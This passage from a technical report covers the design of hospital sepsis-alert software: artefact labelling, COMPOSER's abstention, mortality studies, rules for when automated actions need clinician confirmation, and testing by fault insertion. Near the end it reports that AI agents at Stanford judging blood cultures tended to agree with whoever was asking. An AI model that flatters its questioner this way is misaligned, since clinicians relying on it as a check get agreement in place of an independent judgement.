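A filter can learn only from its labels, and people who label recordings miss many artefacts. Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues (2020), in *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, give the details behind the 32% figure mentioned earlier for artefacts seen live during operations. Two trained medical students noted the start, end and cause of each disturbance in the arterial-line trace. The later annotator worked from stored values and had access to the full medical record but not the students' notes. Each stored value was the median of 12 readings taken over one minute. In the table, a value counts as a live artefact if the disturbance lasted more than 30 seconds of that minute.

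| | Artefact seen live | No artefact seen live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked later as artefact | 38 | 86 | 124 |
| Not marked later | 80 | 5,507 | 5,587 |
| Total | 118 | 5,593 | 5,711 |

Only 38 values were on both lists, although the totals were almost the same, at 118 and 124. A comparison of overall rates would therefore suggest that the two methods agreed. The annotator recognised about half of the values caused by a transducer at the wrong height, but only 3 of the 23 caused by movement or sensor problems.

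A filter that copied the later annotator perfectly would have 100% accuracy against that annotator's labels, but it would miss 80 of the artefacts the students saw in the operating theatre and discard 86 values they had considered sound. The students' labels are not perfect either. Some disturbances they noted may have left the stored pressure close to the true one, and missing those would do little harm to a sepsis score.

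The 94% in the Pittsburgh result is therefore a share of only the artefact that experts recognised. To get better labels, a hospital could ask nurses on one unit to record the time and cause whenever they fix a sensor. This would take effort, but a few weeks of records would show how many faults the filter had missed.

### How COMPOSER decides that it cannot give a score

Abstention means that the system withholds its score and says that it is doing so. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, can return "indeterminate" instead of a number. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built it with a method called conformal prediction, which tests whether a new case resembles cases the model already knows. Every hour it works through these steps:

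1. The software collects the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. If there are several values in the hour, it takes the median, and if there are none, it carries the last one forward.
2. It gives older values less weight. At the setting from which training began, a six-hour-old value keeps 88% of its weight and a day-old value 54%. During training the model learns a separate rate for each measurement.
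3. A neural network condenses the data into 40 numbers.
4. The software compares these numbers with two reference sets from past patients, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without. The developers chose examples with limited missing data on which the model had performed well.
5. For each set, it calculates the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. This share is the p-value. If it is above 0.05 for either set, the model gives a score. If not, the result is indeterminate.

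The software measures how unusual a case is using cosine similarity, which compares the pattern in two lists of numbers. The similarity is 1 when the patterns match and −1 when they are opposite. The lower a case's total similarity to the reference examples, the more unusual it is. In the invented example below, each reference set has 100 cases.

| New case | Non-septic examples at least as unusual | Septic examples at least as unusual | Result |
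|---|---|---|---|
| Stable patient | 40 (p = 0.40) | 1 (p = 0.01) | Score |
| Typical sepsis | 2 (p = 0.02) | 35 (p = 0.35) | Score |
| Breathing rate of 162, most laboratory results missing | 1 (p = 0.01) | 3 (p = 0.03) | Indeterminate |
| Loose electrode: heart rate 176, breathing rate 38 | 2 (p = 0.02) | 9 (p = 0.09) | Score |

The last case gets through because a fast heart rate and fast breathing are a familiar pattern in sepsis. The method detects unfamiliar data, so it can miss errors that look familiar. A plausible false value, such as a systolic pressure of 96 when the true one is 118, is even less likely to stand out. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the numbers, so an extreme case may pass if its pattern is familiar.

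Like the median filters in monitors, COMPOSER's hourly median protects only against brief noise, and only if the record holds enough readings. If the record stores only one heart rate an hour, the median is that reading, even if it is a faulty 176.

### How often it withholds a score

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two health systems. The model withheld its score for about 20% of hours without sepsis (about a quarter in intensive care) and 8% of hours with it. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every score withheld during the hours when the model should have warned of it. The results don't show how many scores the model withheld because of faulty readings and how many because of missing data or an unusual patient.

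In the intensive care units of the second health system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that would be about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. The reduction can't all be attributed to abstention, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's way of weighting older values. The positive predictive values were nearly the same, 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms if both models detected a similar share of sepsis cases.

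A later version of COMPOSER keeps the conformal step and adds a large language model. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, the language model weighs sepsis against other diagnoses, such as heart failure, when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range. This step is meant for borderline cases, which can occur even when a patient's data resemble the training data. It may not catch a faulty reading, because a false heart rate can produce a score far above that range.

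### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model that accounted for age, severity, season and other factors predicted it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 3.5) is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths in five months.

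However, actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so mortality fell by only 0.8 points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The prediction may be right, since the period after the launch included a winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But both departments used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months to check it against. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital and not at the other.

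The number of patients counted as having sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to treat more mild cases, the count could include more of them, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. But the patients' other illnesses and their organ failure scores at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods, and winter could also explain the extra cases.

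Nurses received the alerts, and in more than half of cases they said they would notify a doctor at once. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, surveyed staff after the launch. Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, while none of the more experienced physicians did. COMPOSER may have saved lives by speeding up treatment, but the study by Boussina and colleagues can't show how much abstention contributed. They also did not measure the effect on patients without sepsis, who would benefit most from fewer false alerts.

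### What clinicians do when a prediction is missing

Developers often assume that if the software withholds a prediction, clinicians will decide as well as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, not suspected sepsis. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, so clinicians decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

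Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For the last six, 125 randomly assigned clinicians saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should decide for themselves. The results cover only the conditions for which the predictions were wrong or withheld.

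| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatment. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, so withholding a wrong prediction was no better than showing it at preventing missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not.

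Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that they understood the message. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to other diagnoses. For example, a doctor who sees "heart failure: likely" and no prediction for pneumonia may think mostly about the heart. The second explanation matters less for a sepsis system with a single score, because withholding that score leaves no other predictions on the screen.

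Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to decision software, but by only 2 points among those who had used it before. Practice might therefore help, but the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

The experiment had several limitations. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and deliberately made about 11% of those withheld correct ones. A real system would have to guess which predictions were wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later mistakes. The experiment was also an online survey, so participants couldn't go back to the bedside. Even so, a hospital can't assume that withholding a prediction has no effect on treatment.

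### Choosing what to suppress and what to show

Every defence hides something, so the hospital has to decide which losses it can accept.

| Defence | What it suppresses | What it may delay or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Implausible values | Little, if the limits are wide |
| Rate-of-change check | Sudden jumps | The start of a real rhythm disturbance |
| Signal quality index | Noisy waveforms | Readings from shivering or restless patients |
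| Sensor comparison | Faults in one sensor | Real changes in patients with a weak pulse |
| Waiting time | Brief disturbances | Every real change, for as long as the wait |
| Learned classifier | Patterns labelled as artefact | Real alerts that look similar |
| Abstention | Scores from unfamiliar data | Warnings about unusual patients |

When a reading is suspect, software can calculate the score over a range of possible values instead of trusting the reading or withholding the score. In the invented three-input model, suppose the ECG is unreliable but a nurse has counted 18 breaths a minute and the systolic pressure is 118. The risk is about 1% at a heart rate of 60 and 31% at 176, so the patient stays below the 50% alert threshold either way. For a patient with a breathing rate of 30 and a pressure of 95, the risk is 21% at a heart rate of 80 and 54% at 130. The missing heart rate could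 determine whether this patient triggers an alert, so the software should prompt staff to check the pulse at once.

When the system withholds a score, staff need to know why and what to do. A useful message might read: "No sepsis score since 02:10. Heart rate signal unreliable. Risk unknown, not low. Check electrodes and count the pulse." If the data are unfamiliar to the model rather than faulty, the message should say so, because replacing an electrode won't help. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. In the San Diego emergency departments, nurses saw an alert only when the score exceeded the threshold, so the absence of an alert could mean either a low score or an indeterminate result.

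Interrupting staff for every missing score would add to alert fatigue. If a 20-bed intensive care unit had no score for a quarter of patient-hours, hourly notices would total 120 a day. A grey marker beside the patient's name would be enough for a short gap. The system should interrupt a nurse only if the gap lasts or the remaining readings are worrying.

The hospital also has to decide what happens after someone fixes the sensor. In San Diego, nurses could answer an alert by choosing "no infection suspected", or by saying that treatment was in progress or that they would notify a doctor. The first answer silenced further alerts about that patient for eight hours. None of the three let a nurse report a loose electrode. A fourth answer, "faulty reading", could make the software discard the false values, recalculate the score as soon as new ones arrive and leave later alerts switched on.

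## Turning alerts into drafts that a clinician must confirm

Filters and withheld scores won't stop every false alert, so a hospital also has to decide what an alert can trigger before anyone has examined the patient. A false alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside takes a few minutes of the nurse's time, but one that starts two litres of fluid may leave a patient with kidney failure struggling to breathe.

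### From a displayed score to automatic action

| Degree of automation | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Show a score | Displays a number or an icon | Nothing happens |
| Suggest an action | Recommends, for example, a lactate test | Nothing happens |
| Prepare a draft order | Fills in an order that has no effect until a clinician confirms it | Nothing happens |
| Act unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | The action goes ahead |
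| Act alone | Carries out the action at once | The action has already happened |

TREWS shows a score and an icon beside the patient's name. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a tool at Penn State's Hershey Medical Center that went further. When a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the sepsis criteria, an alert appeared and offered to open a "sepsis advisor". The advisor listed the patient's recent blood tests, allergies and current antibiotics next to a menu of tests, antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors. The doctor had to choose items from the menu and sign before the patient received any of them.

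Newer products draft the orders themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that since February 2026 Oracle's software has listened to appointments and drafted orders for tests, scans and prescriptions, which a physician reviews and approves. Epic describes a similar tool that drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders. These drafts are based on what people say in the room, so a false heart rate from a loose electrode would affect them only if somebody read it aloud. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), Epic will make a platform for building agents that act across a hospital's workflows widely available in 2027. A hospital could presumably connect one of these agents to a sepsis score, and a false reading could then affect a draft without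 anyone saying it aloud.

No published sepsis system appears to give drugs or fluid unless someone stops it. But a protocol can have the same effect without software. In Henderson, the default after an alert was to give fluid, and Adam Hart had to refuse in order to prevent it.

Calling staff is one task that software already commonly does on its own. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, has run a deterioration model on step-down units since May 2025. The model updates each patient's risk estimate every 20 minutes, pages staff automatically when the risk is high enough, and then pauses further notifications about that patient.

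*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent is more autonomous than its configuration suggests if people approve its proposals as a formality. Similarly, if a doctor signs every sepsis draft without reading it, the software is in effect placing the orders.

### Automatic calls to the rapid response team

The strongest argument against requiring confirmation for everything comes from 11 New Jersey hospitals, whose results Thomas Nahass and colleagues published in NEJM AI in July 2026. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of serious decline from any cause, not only sepsis. When a patient's score passed 60 out of 100, the software sent a message to the rapid response team's phones without requiring confirmation from the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor.

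Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, so the extra visits didn't fill the unit with patients who had no need of it.

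After adjustment for risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The unadjusted fall was 24%, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with. An 18% fall in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. That is still a large effect, but the study compared care before and after a launch, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of it.

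The automatic messages probably don't explain the whole fall in deaths either. Activations rose by about 122 per 1,000 high-risk stays, while deaths fell by about 33 per 1,000 after adjustment. If the extra visits alone were responsible, about one in four of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Some patients may have benefited because the team reached them sooner. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the messages to the team.

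People also kept more control than the word "automatic" suggests. Even after the launch, most high-risk stays had no activation. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) lists rules that block some messages, for example when a patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care. In many of the remaining cases, the team presumably read the message and decided not to go. One of the rules blocks the message if there was a sepsis alert in the previous six hours, even if that alert was false. Muting repeat alerts has the same weakness.

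*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that hospitals fail to rescue deteriorating patients mostly because someone at the bedside did not raise the alarm. Having the bedside nurse confirm each alert would bring back that dependence on bedside staff. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the New Jersey hospitals chose the response team instead, partly to avoid the delays this can cause, and that each message gave the main reason for the alert. The hospitals also adjusted the system when it proved oversensitive and tried it in four hospitals before the rest.

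Other studies support this, though their evidence varies in strength. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 16% lower mortality in the 30 days after an alert (margin of error 10% to 22%) when a model identified patients for rapid response teams. A cluster-randomised trial of 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found mortality of 0.55% on units with an early warning system and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. That system used nurses' documentation, so it should be less exposed to faulty sensors than a score based on vital signs.

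*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold in one hospital, where an alert prompted a nurse and a physician to discuss the patient. Escalations such as rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care became less frequent. In New Jersey, rapid response calls increased, and the researchers also took that as a sign of success, so a hospital shouldn't judge such a system by the number of calls alone.

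Calling staff to check a patient is easy to reverse, but it can still affect treatment. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a system relayed abnormal vital signs directly to the response team. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients to 147 of 2,263. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Most of those treatments may have been right, but a team that expects a sick patient is more likely to give treatment, so a false call can lead to a needless drug that the software never ordered.

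### Deciding which actions need confirmation

We can extend the treatment threshold from the bedside checks into a rule for automation. As before, p is the probability of sepsis, B the benefit of the action for a patient who has it and H the harm to one who doesn't. H should include only the harm that remains after somebody notices the mistake and stops the action, so H is smaller when an action is easier to reverse. The rule also needs c, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would catch, and W, the harm that waiting for the reviewer does to a patient with sepsis.

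Software should act without confirmation only if both of these hold:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

p × W > (1 − p) × c × H

The first condition means that the action does more good than harm even if it follows every alert. The second means that waiting for a reviewer does more harm than the reviewer prevents. The values below are invented, as in the earlier table, with c assumed to be 83%.

| Action | p | B | H | W | First condition | Second condition |
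|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the response team | 12% | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 > 0.4: met | 0.48 > 0.37: met |
| Antibiotics, not in shock | 12% | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.8 < 4.4: not met | 0.06 < 3.7: not met |
| Antibiotics, not in shock | 50% | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 > 2.5: met | 0.25 < 2.1: not met |
| 2.1 litres of fluid, heart failure | 50% | 20 | 60 | 1 | 10 < 30: not met | 0.5 < 25: not met |

Only the call meets the conditions for going out automatically, and it does so narrowly. If the team is so stretched that a wasted visit takes it away from another sick patient, H might be 1 instead of 0.5. The second condition then fails (0.48 against 0.73), and a nurse should screen the alerts first. The same applies if visits often end in needless treatment.

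Antibiotics still need a doctor's confirmation even when the model is more accurate. At a 50% chance of sepsis, giving them after every alert would do more good than harm, but a doctor's review still prevents much more harm than a few minutes' delay causes. Even for a patient in shock, automatic antibiotics at a 12% risk would make sense only if W were above 30 points, and no short delay removes a third of the drug's whole benefit.

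When reviewers have stopped reading the drafts, the hospital should improve the review or withdraw the drafts, and not let the software prescribe. If the reviewer catches nothing, c is zero and confirmation only adds delay, so automatic treatment seems better under the second condition. But at a 12% risk, antibiotics fail the first condition whoever reviews them.

Published frameworks propose similar rules without the arithmetic. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts a software agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The agent takes low-risk actions freely, never takes certain others, and asks a person about the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* would put human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, where it has the most effect, rather than at the end as a nominal final review. *Designing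 and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* would let software flag a missing appointment, but would require confirmation for suggesting an overdue kidney test and would leave starting a medicine to the clinician. It also adjusts the risk level to the patient. For example, scheduling a follow-up visit is usually harmless but carries more risk after a recent episode of low blood pressure.

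There is no accepted standard to copy. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy, or what level of review is still meaningful. For sepsis alerts, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Action | Harm that can't be undone | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a nurse to repeat the vital signs | A few minutes of work | None |
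| Call the response team | A wasted visit | None, unless the team is overstretched |
| Lactate and blood cultures | A needle stick, perhaps a contaminated culture | Bedside nurse, after seeing the patient |
| First dose of antibiotics | Allergic reaction, some added resistance | Prescriber, after a repeat of any suspect reading |
| 250 millilitres of fluid | Usually little | Prescriber, with a reassessment afterwards |
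| 2.1 litres of fluid | Fluid in the lungs, possibly dialysis | Prescriber at the bedside, after checking heart and kidneys |

### What a good draft contains

A draft should make the software's errors easy to notice. The example below is for the invented patient with the loose electrode, who is now also on dialysis.

| Part of the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Lactate and blood cultures. No drugs or fluid proposed yet |
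| Readings, with source and time | Heart rate 176 and breathing rate 38 (both from the ECG electrodes, 02:10). Systolic pressure 118 (cuff, 01:30) |
| Signal quality | ECG noisy since 02:02. Oximeter shows a pulse of 88 |
| Facts against sepsis or standard treatment | No fever. On dialysis: large fluid volumes may be dangerous |
| Needed first | Feel the pulse and count the breaths for a minute |
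| Who may confirm | Tests: bedside nurse. Drugs and fluid: prescriber |
| Reasons to refuse | Faulty reading / other diagnosis / already treated / other |
| If nobody answers | Charge nurse at 02:20, response team at 02:30. Draft expires at 03:10. No treatment starts |

The source of a reading matters as much as its value. Once a doctor can see that both alarming values came from the same electrodes, the second no longer looks like confirmation of the first. Clinicians want this kind of detail. *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024) reports interviews with 12 clinicians who worked through simulated sepsis cases. None mentioned the risk score in their first analysis, and when asked about it, they weren't sure how to apply it. They wanted to know what went into the score, how well it had performed in testing and how it had changed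 over time.

Evidence against sepsis is harder to gather because it may be anywhere in the chart. In *Linezolid‐Associated Lactic Acidosis Triggering a Sepsis Alert*, a woman was taking linezolid, an antibiotic that can raise lactate, for a bone infection in her foot. Her high lactate set off a sepsis alert. Her doctors continued the drug for three more days to finish the treatment, and her lactate was normal at follow-up. The high reading was accurate, so repeating the test would only have confirmed it. A draft that listed the lactate but not the linezolid would have left out the explanation.

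Clinicians should also confirm each item in the draft separately. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* covers 659 children who had a sepsis alert on admission. Doctors took blood cultures from 80% of them and gave intravenous fluids to 33%, but formally managed only 8% as having sepsis. If each alert had produced an all-or-nothing sepsis order, doctors would have had to refuse about 600 of the 659 orders, including many for children whose blood they wanted to culture.

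Refusing a draft should take no more clicks than confirming it, and more people should be able to refuse. Only a prescriber can sign for a drug, but any nurse at the bedside should have a button to put the draft on hold and call a doctor, which would have helped Hart. The choice of reasons for refusing also matters. The Penn State alert let doctors record that the cause was not infection, that the patient had just had surgery or that they planned comfort care. It had no option for a faulty reading or for a patient already receiving treatment, and about a third of the trainees who found the tools unhelpful asked for the second option.

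If no one responds to a draft, the system should call more staff to the patient but never start a treatment. Drafts should also expire, so that a doctor who opens one at 6 a.m. can't use it to order fluid based on a blood pressure taken at 1:30.

### How confirmation fails

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of safety research, describes how people who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny. It calls this approval fatigue and cites AI companies that regard it as a core weakness of human oversight. Microsoft addresses the problem by asking people only about actions that are uncertain or have a large impact.

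Staff are more likely to learn to refuse sepsis drafts than to approve them, because sepsis alerts are usually wrong. Users of a reliable assistant learn to click "approve" because its proposals are usually right. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, one clinician admitted to choosing "no suspected sepsis" countless times just to clear the screen. Refusing by habit protects patients from needless fluid, but it also discards the drafts for patients who have sepsis. On a unit with a strict protocol, staff may instead approve by habit, because they don't have to explain an approval.

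Even a doctor who reads a draft carefully and doubts its prefilled dose may settle on one close to it. In the London simulation, physicians moved their doses towards unsafe recommendations about as much as towards safe ones. A doctor who sees 2.1 litres of fluid in the draft may cut it to 1.5, when the right amount for this patient may be none. Leaving the field blank avoids this anchoring but makes arithmetic errors more likely. The draft should probably start at 250 millilitres and calculate a larger volume only after the doctor has answered a question about the patient's heart and kidneys.

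Protocols also add pressure, and Nguyen and colleagues report criticism that SEP-1 may encourage needless treatment. If the confirm button sits beside a countdown to the SEP-1 deadline, a doctor who declines seems to be failing the measure. The draft could instead let the doctor decline and document why this patient should not have the standard volume of fluid.

Confirmation also takes time. Even under TREWS, about a quarter of flagged patients had no recorded judgement after three hours, which is too long to wait in septic shock. A waiting draft may make matters worse if the nurse assumes the doctor has seen it and the doctor assumes the nurse would have called. This is a good reason to send the call automatically while the drug order waits for confirmation.

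### Evidence on prompts, required reasons and defaults

Doctors may not use drafts even when they are available. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State in 2022. Of the 80 who knew the sepsis alert, only nine had ever used the advisor with its ready-made orders. Some of the others were paediatric trainees, who rarely saw the adult-only alert, but without them the share is still just 13%. More than a quarter didn't know they could open the advisor from the alert, and 45% didn't know how to suppress the alert, which reappeared each time they opened the chart. Among those who found the tools unhelpful, 88% supported switching the alert off for the time being. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

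The INSPIRE trials, which randomised hospitals rather than patients, tested a much better prompt. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 36,861 patients with cancer in the four trials. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, the software estimated the patient's risk of an infection resistant to standard drugs. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic instead. Doctors could override it for any reason. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of infection, with no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays.

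Unlike a typical sepsis alert, this prompt appeared only when a doctor was about to do something questionable, gave a figure for that patient and offered an alternative. A sepsis system could usefully do the same when a doctor orders 2.1 litres of fluid for a patient on dialysis. However, the trials excluded critically ill patients and tested which antibiotic doctors chose, not whether they gave one. The doctors in the prompt group also received education and feedback on their own prescribing, so the prompt may not have caused the whole reduction.

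The trials don't show whether requiring a reason helps, because doctors in both the intervention and comparison hospitals had to give an indication for every antibiotic order. Having to give a reason probably makes some people think, but it also takes time, so asking for one only when a doctor refuses a draft would push them towards confirming it. If the hospital wants reasons, it should ask for one whether the doctor confirms or refuses, or ask when someone confirms the riskier choice.

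Defaults are a less noticeable kind of prompt, and they can differ from item to item on the same form. In the 2015 sepsis order set described in *Multifaceted interventions to decrease mortality in patients with severe sepsis/septic shock*, the designers ticked the lactate tests in advance but deliberately left the central line, a catheter in a large vein, unticked. Doctors had to choose the antibiotic themselves. These settings suit the harm each item could do, except that the form also specified at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram. The project changed several things at once, so it can't show what effect the ticked boxes had.

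Evidence from other kinds of draft is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in real clinics used AI-written drafts of replies to patients, and those who did nearly always edited them. This is some evidence against blind approval, but people edit a letter for tone and length, which takes less knowledge of the patient than spotting a false heart rate in an order. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of draft letters to cancer patients, warns that relying on expert review assumes the reviewers will find every critical error, which automation bias may prevent.

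### Second readers and the drafts that get through

Suppose the software prepares 100 drafts for sepsis treatment and 88 are wrong because the patients don't have sepsis, the same share as among the original Epic model's alerts at Michigan. The rates at which reviewers catch mistakes are illustrative. The 83% rate comes from the London simulation, where the unsafe doses were extreme, and the 60% rate is invented.

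| Review | Wrong drafts confirmed |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 35 |
| One reviewer who catches 83% | 15 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60%, independently | 14 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60% but miss the same drafts | 35 |

Even the better single reviewer lets through 15 wrong drafts, more than the total number of right ones (12). More than half of the confirmed orders would therefore be for patients without sepsis, although this reviewer does well by the standards of the experiments. That share could be higher, because the London physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At that rate, three or four of the 12 patients with sepsis would lose their treatment order.

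A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. Two doctors looking at the same monitor are likely to miss the same loose electrode, but a doctor who reads the chart and a nurse who feels the pulse are much less likely to make the same mistake. Hospitals have some experience with a nurse as second reader. Nguyen and colleagues describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultation. Full compliance with SEP-1 rose from 68.4% to 78.3%, but compliance doesn't show whether the reviewers stopped any needless treatment.

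Software could act as the second reader, at least for the chart. Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, asked AI agents at Stanford to judge whether blood cultures had been appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity, and their answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question. They also tended to agree with whoever was asking, so they would add little protection as a second reader. The software may be more useful if it searches the chart for dialysis, heart failure or linezolid and lists what it finds, leaving the decision to the doctor.

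Preparing fewer wrong drafts would help more than adding reviewers. Under TREWS, about half of the patients whose alert a clinician confirmed met the sepsis criteria. If the software drafted treatment only after that confirmation, about 49 of 100 drafts would be wrong instead of 88, and a reviewer who caught 83% of those would miss about eight. The reviewer would probably miss more, because a clinician who has just confirmed an alert is less likely to reject the order that follows. Repeating the measurement before the draft appears avoids this problem because it gives the clinician new evidence. For the patient with the loose electrode, a nurse would count a pulse of 88 and 18 breaths a minute, the risk would fall back to 3%, and the software would not draft a treatment order.

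## Testing the system, watching it in use and meeting the rules

A hospital can't tell from a vendor's figures how its own monitors, records and staff will affect the alerts, so it needs to test the system in stages, starting with those where a mistake can't affect a patient.

| Stage | What staff see | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nothing | How often local alerts would be right |
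| Fault insertion | Nothing | What a faulty reading does to the score |
| Simulation | Alerts about invented patients | Whether staff catch false alerts |
| Staged release | Real alerts, a few units at a time | How care changes, including needless treatment |

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as their data arrive, but the software hides the results from staff. This tests the connection to the patient record as well as the model, so it can reveal problems such as a temperature in the wrong unit or a laboratory result that arrives six hours late. Because staff don't see the alerts, the alerts also can't prompt treatment that later makes them count as correct.

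The length of the trial depends on how many patients with sepsis the hospital sees. If the true sensitivity is 80%, measuring it to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 240 such patients, or two months at four a day. A single unit that sees 20 in that time would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The rate of false alerts becomes clear much sooner because most patients don't have sepsis.

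The trial should cover every hour of every stay, including hours with old or missing data. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) shows why with BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, BEACON's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried. A clinician could easily take the falling score as a sign of recovery.

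BEACON's developers looked for this effect before launch and found only a minor one. But their analysis left out times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the effect is worst.

### Inserting faults into recorded data

The hospital can use recordings from the silent trial to test faults. It runs each patient's data through the system twice, once unchanged and once with a fault added, so any difference in the score comes from the fault. A reasonable starting set would be:

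| Fault | Change to the data | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Loose electrode | Heart rate doubled and breathing rate raised by 20, together | 1, 10 and 60 minutes |
| Monitor misses small heartbeats | Heart rate halved | 10 minutes and 4 hours |
| Arterial transducer 30 cm too high | All pressures 22 mmHg lower | 1 and 8 hours |
| Finger clip half off | Oxygen saturation lowered to 90% | 1, 10 and 60 minutes |
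| Armpit probe loses contact | Temperature below 36 °C | 10 minutes |
| Electrode falls off | False values, then no values | 30 minutes and 4 hours |
| Wrong patient number | Another patient's vital signs | 1 and 8 hours |

Testers should insert the fault as early in the chain as possible, ideally in the waveform. If they change only the heart rate stored in the record, they bypass the monitor's averaging and signal checks and will overestimate the effect of brief noise. To simulate a loose electrode, they also need to insert both of its false values together, because neither alone triggered an alert in the invented model.

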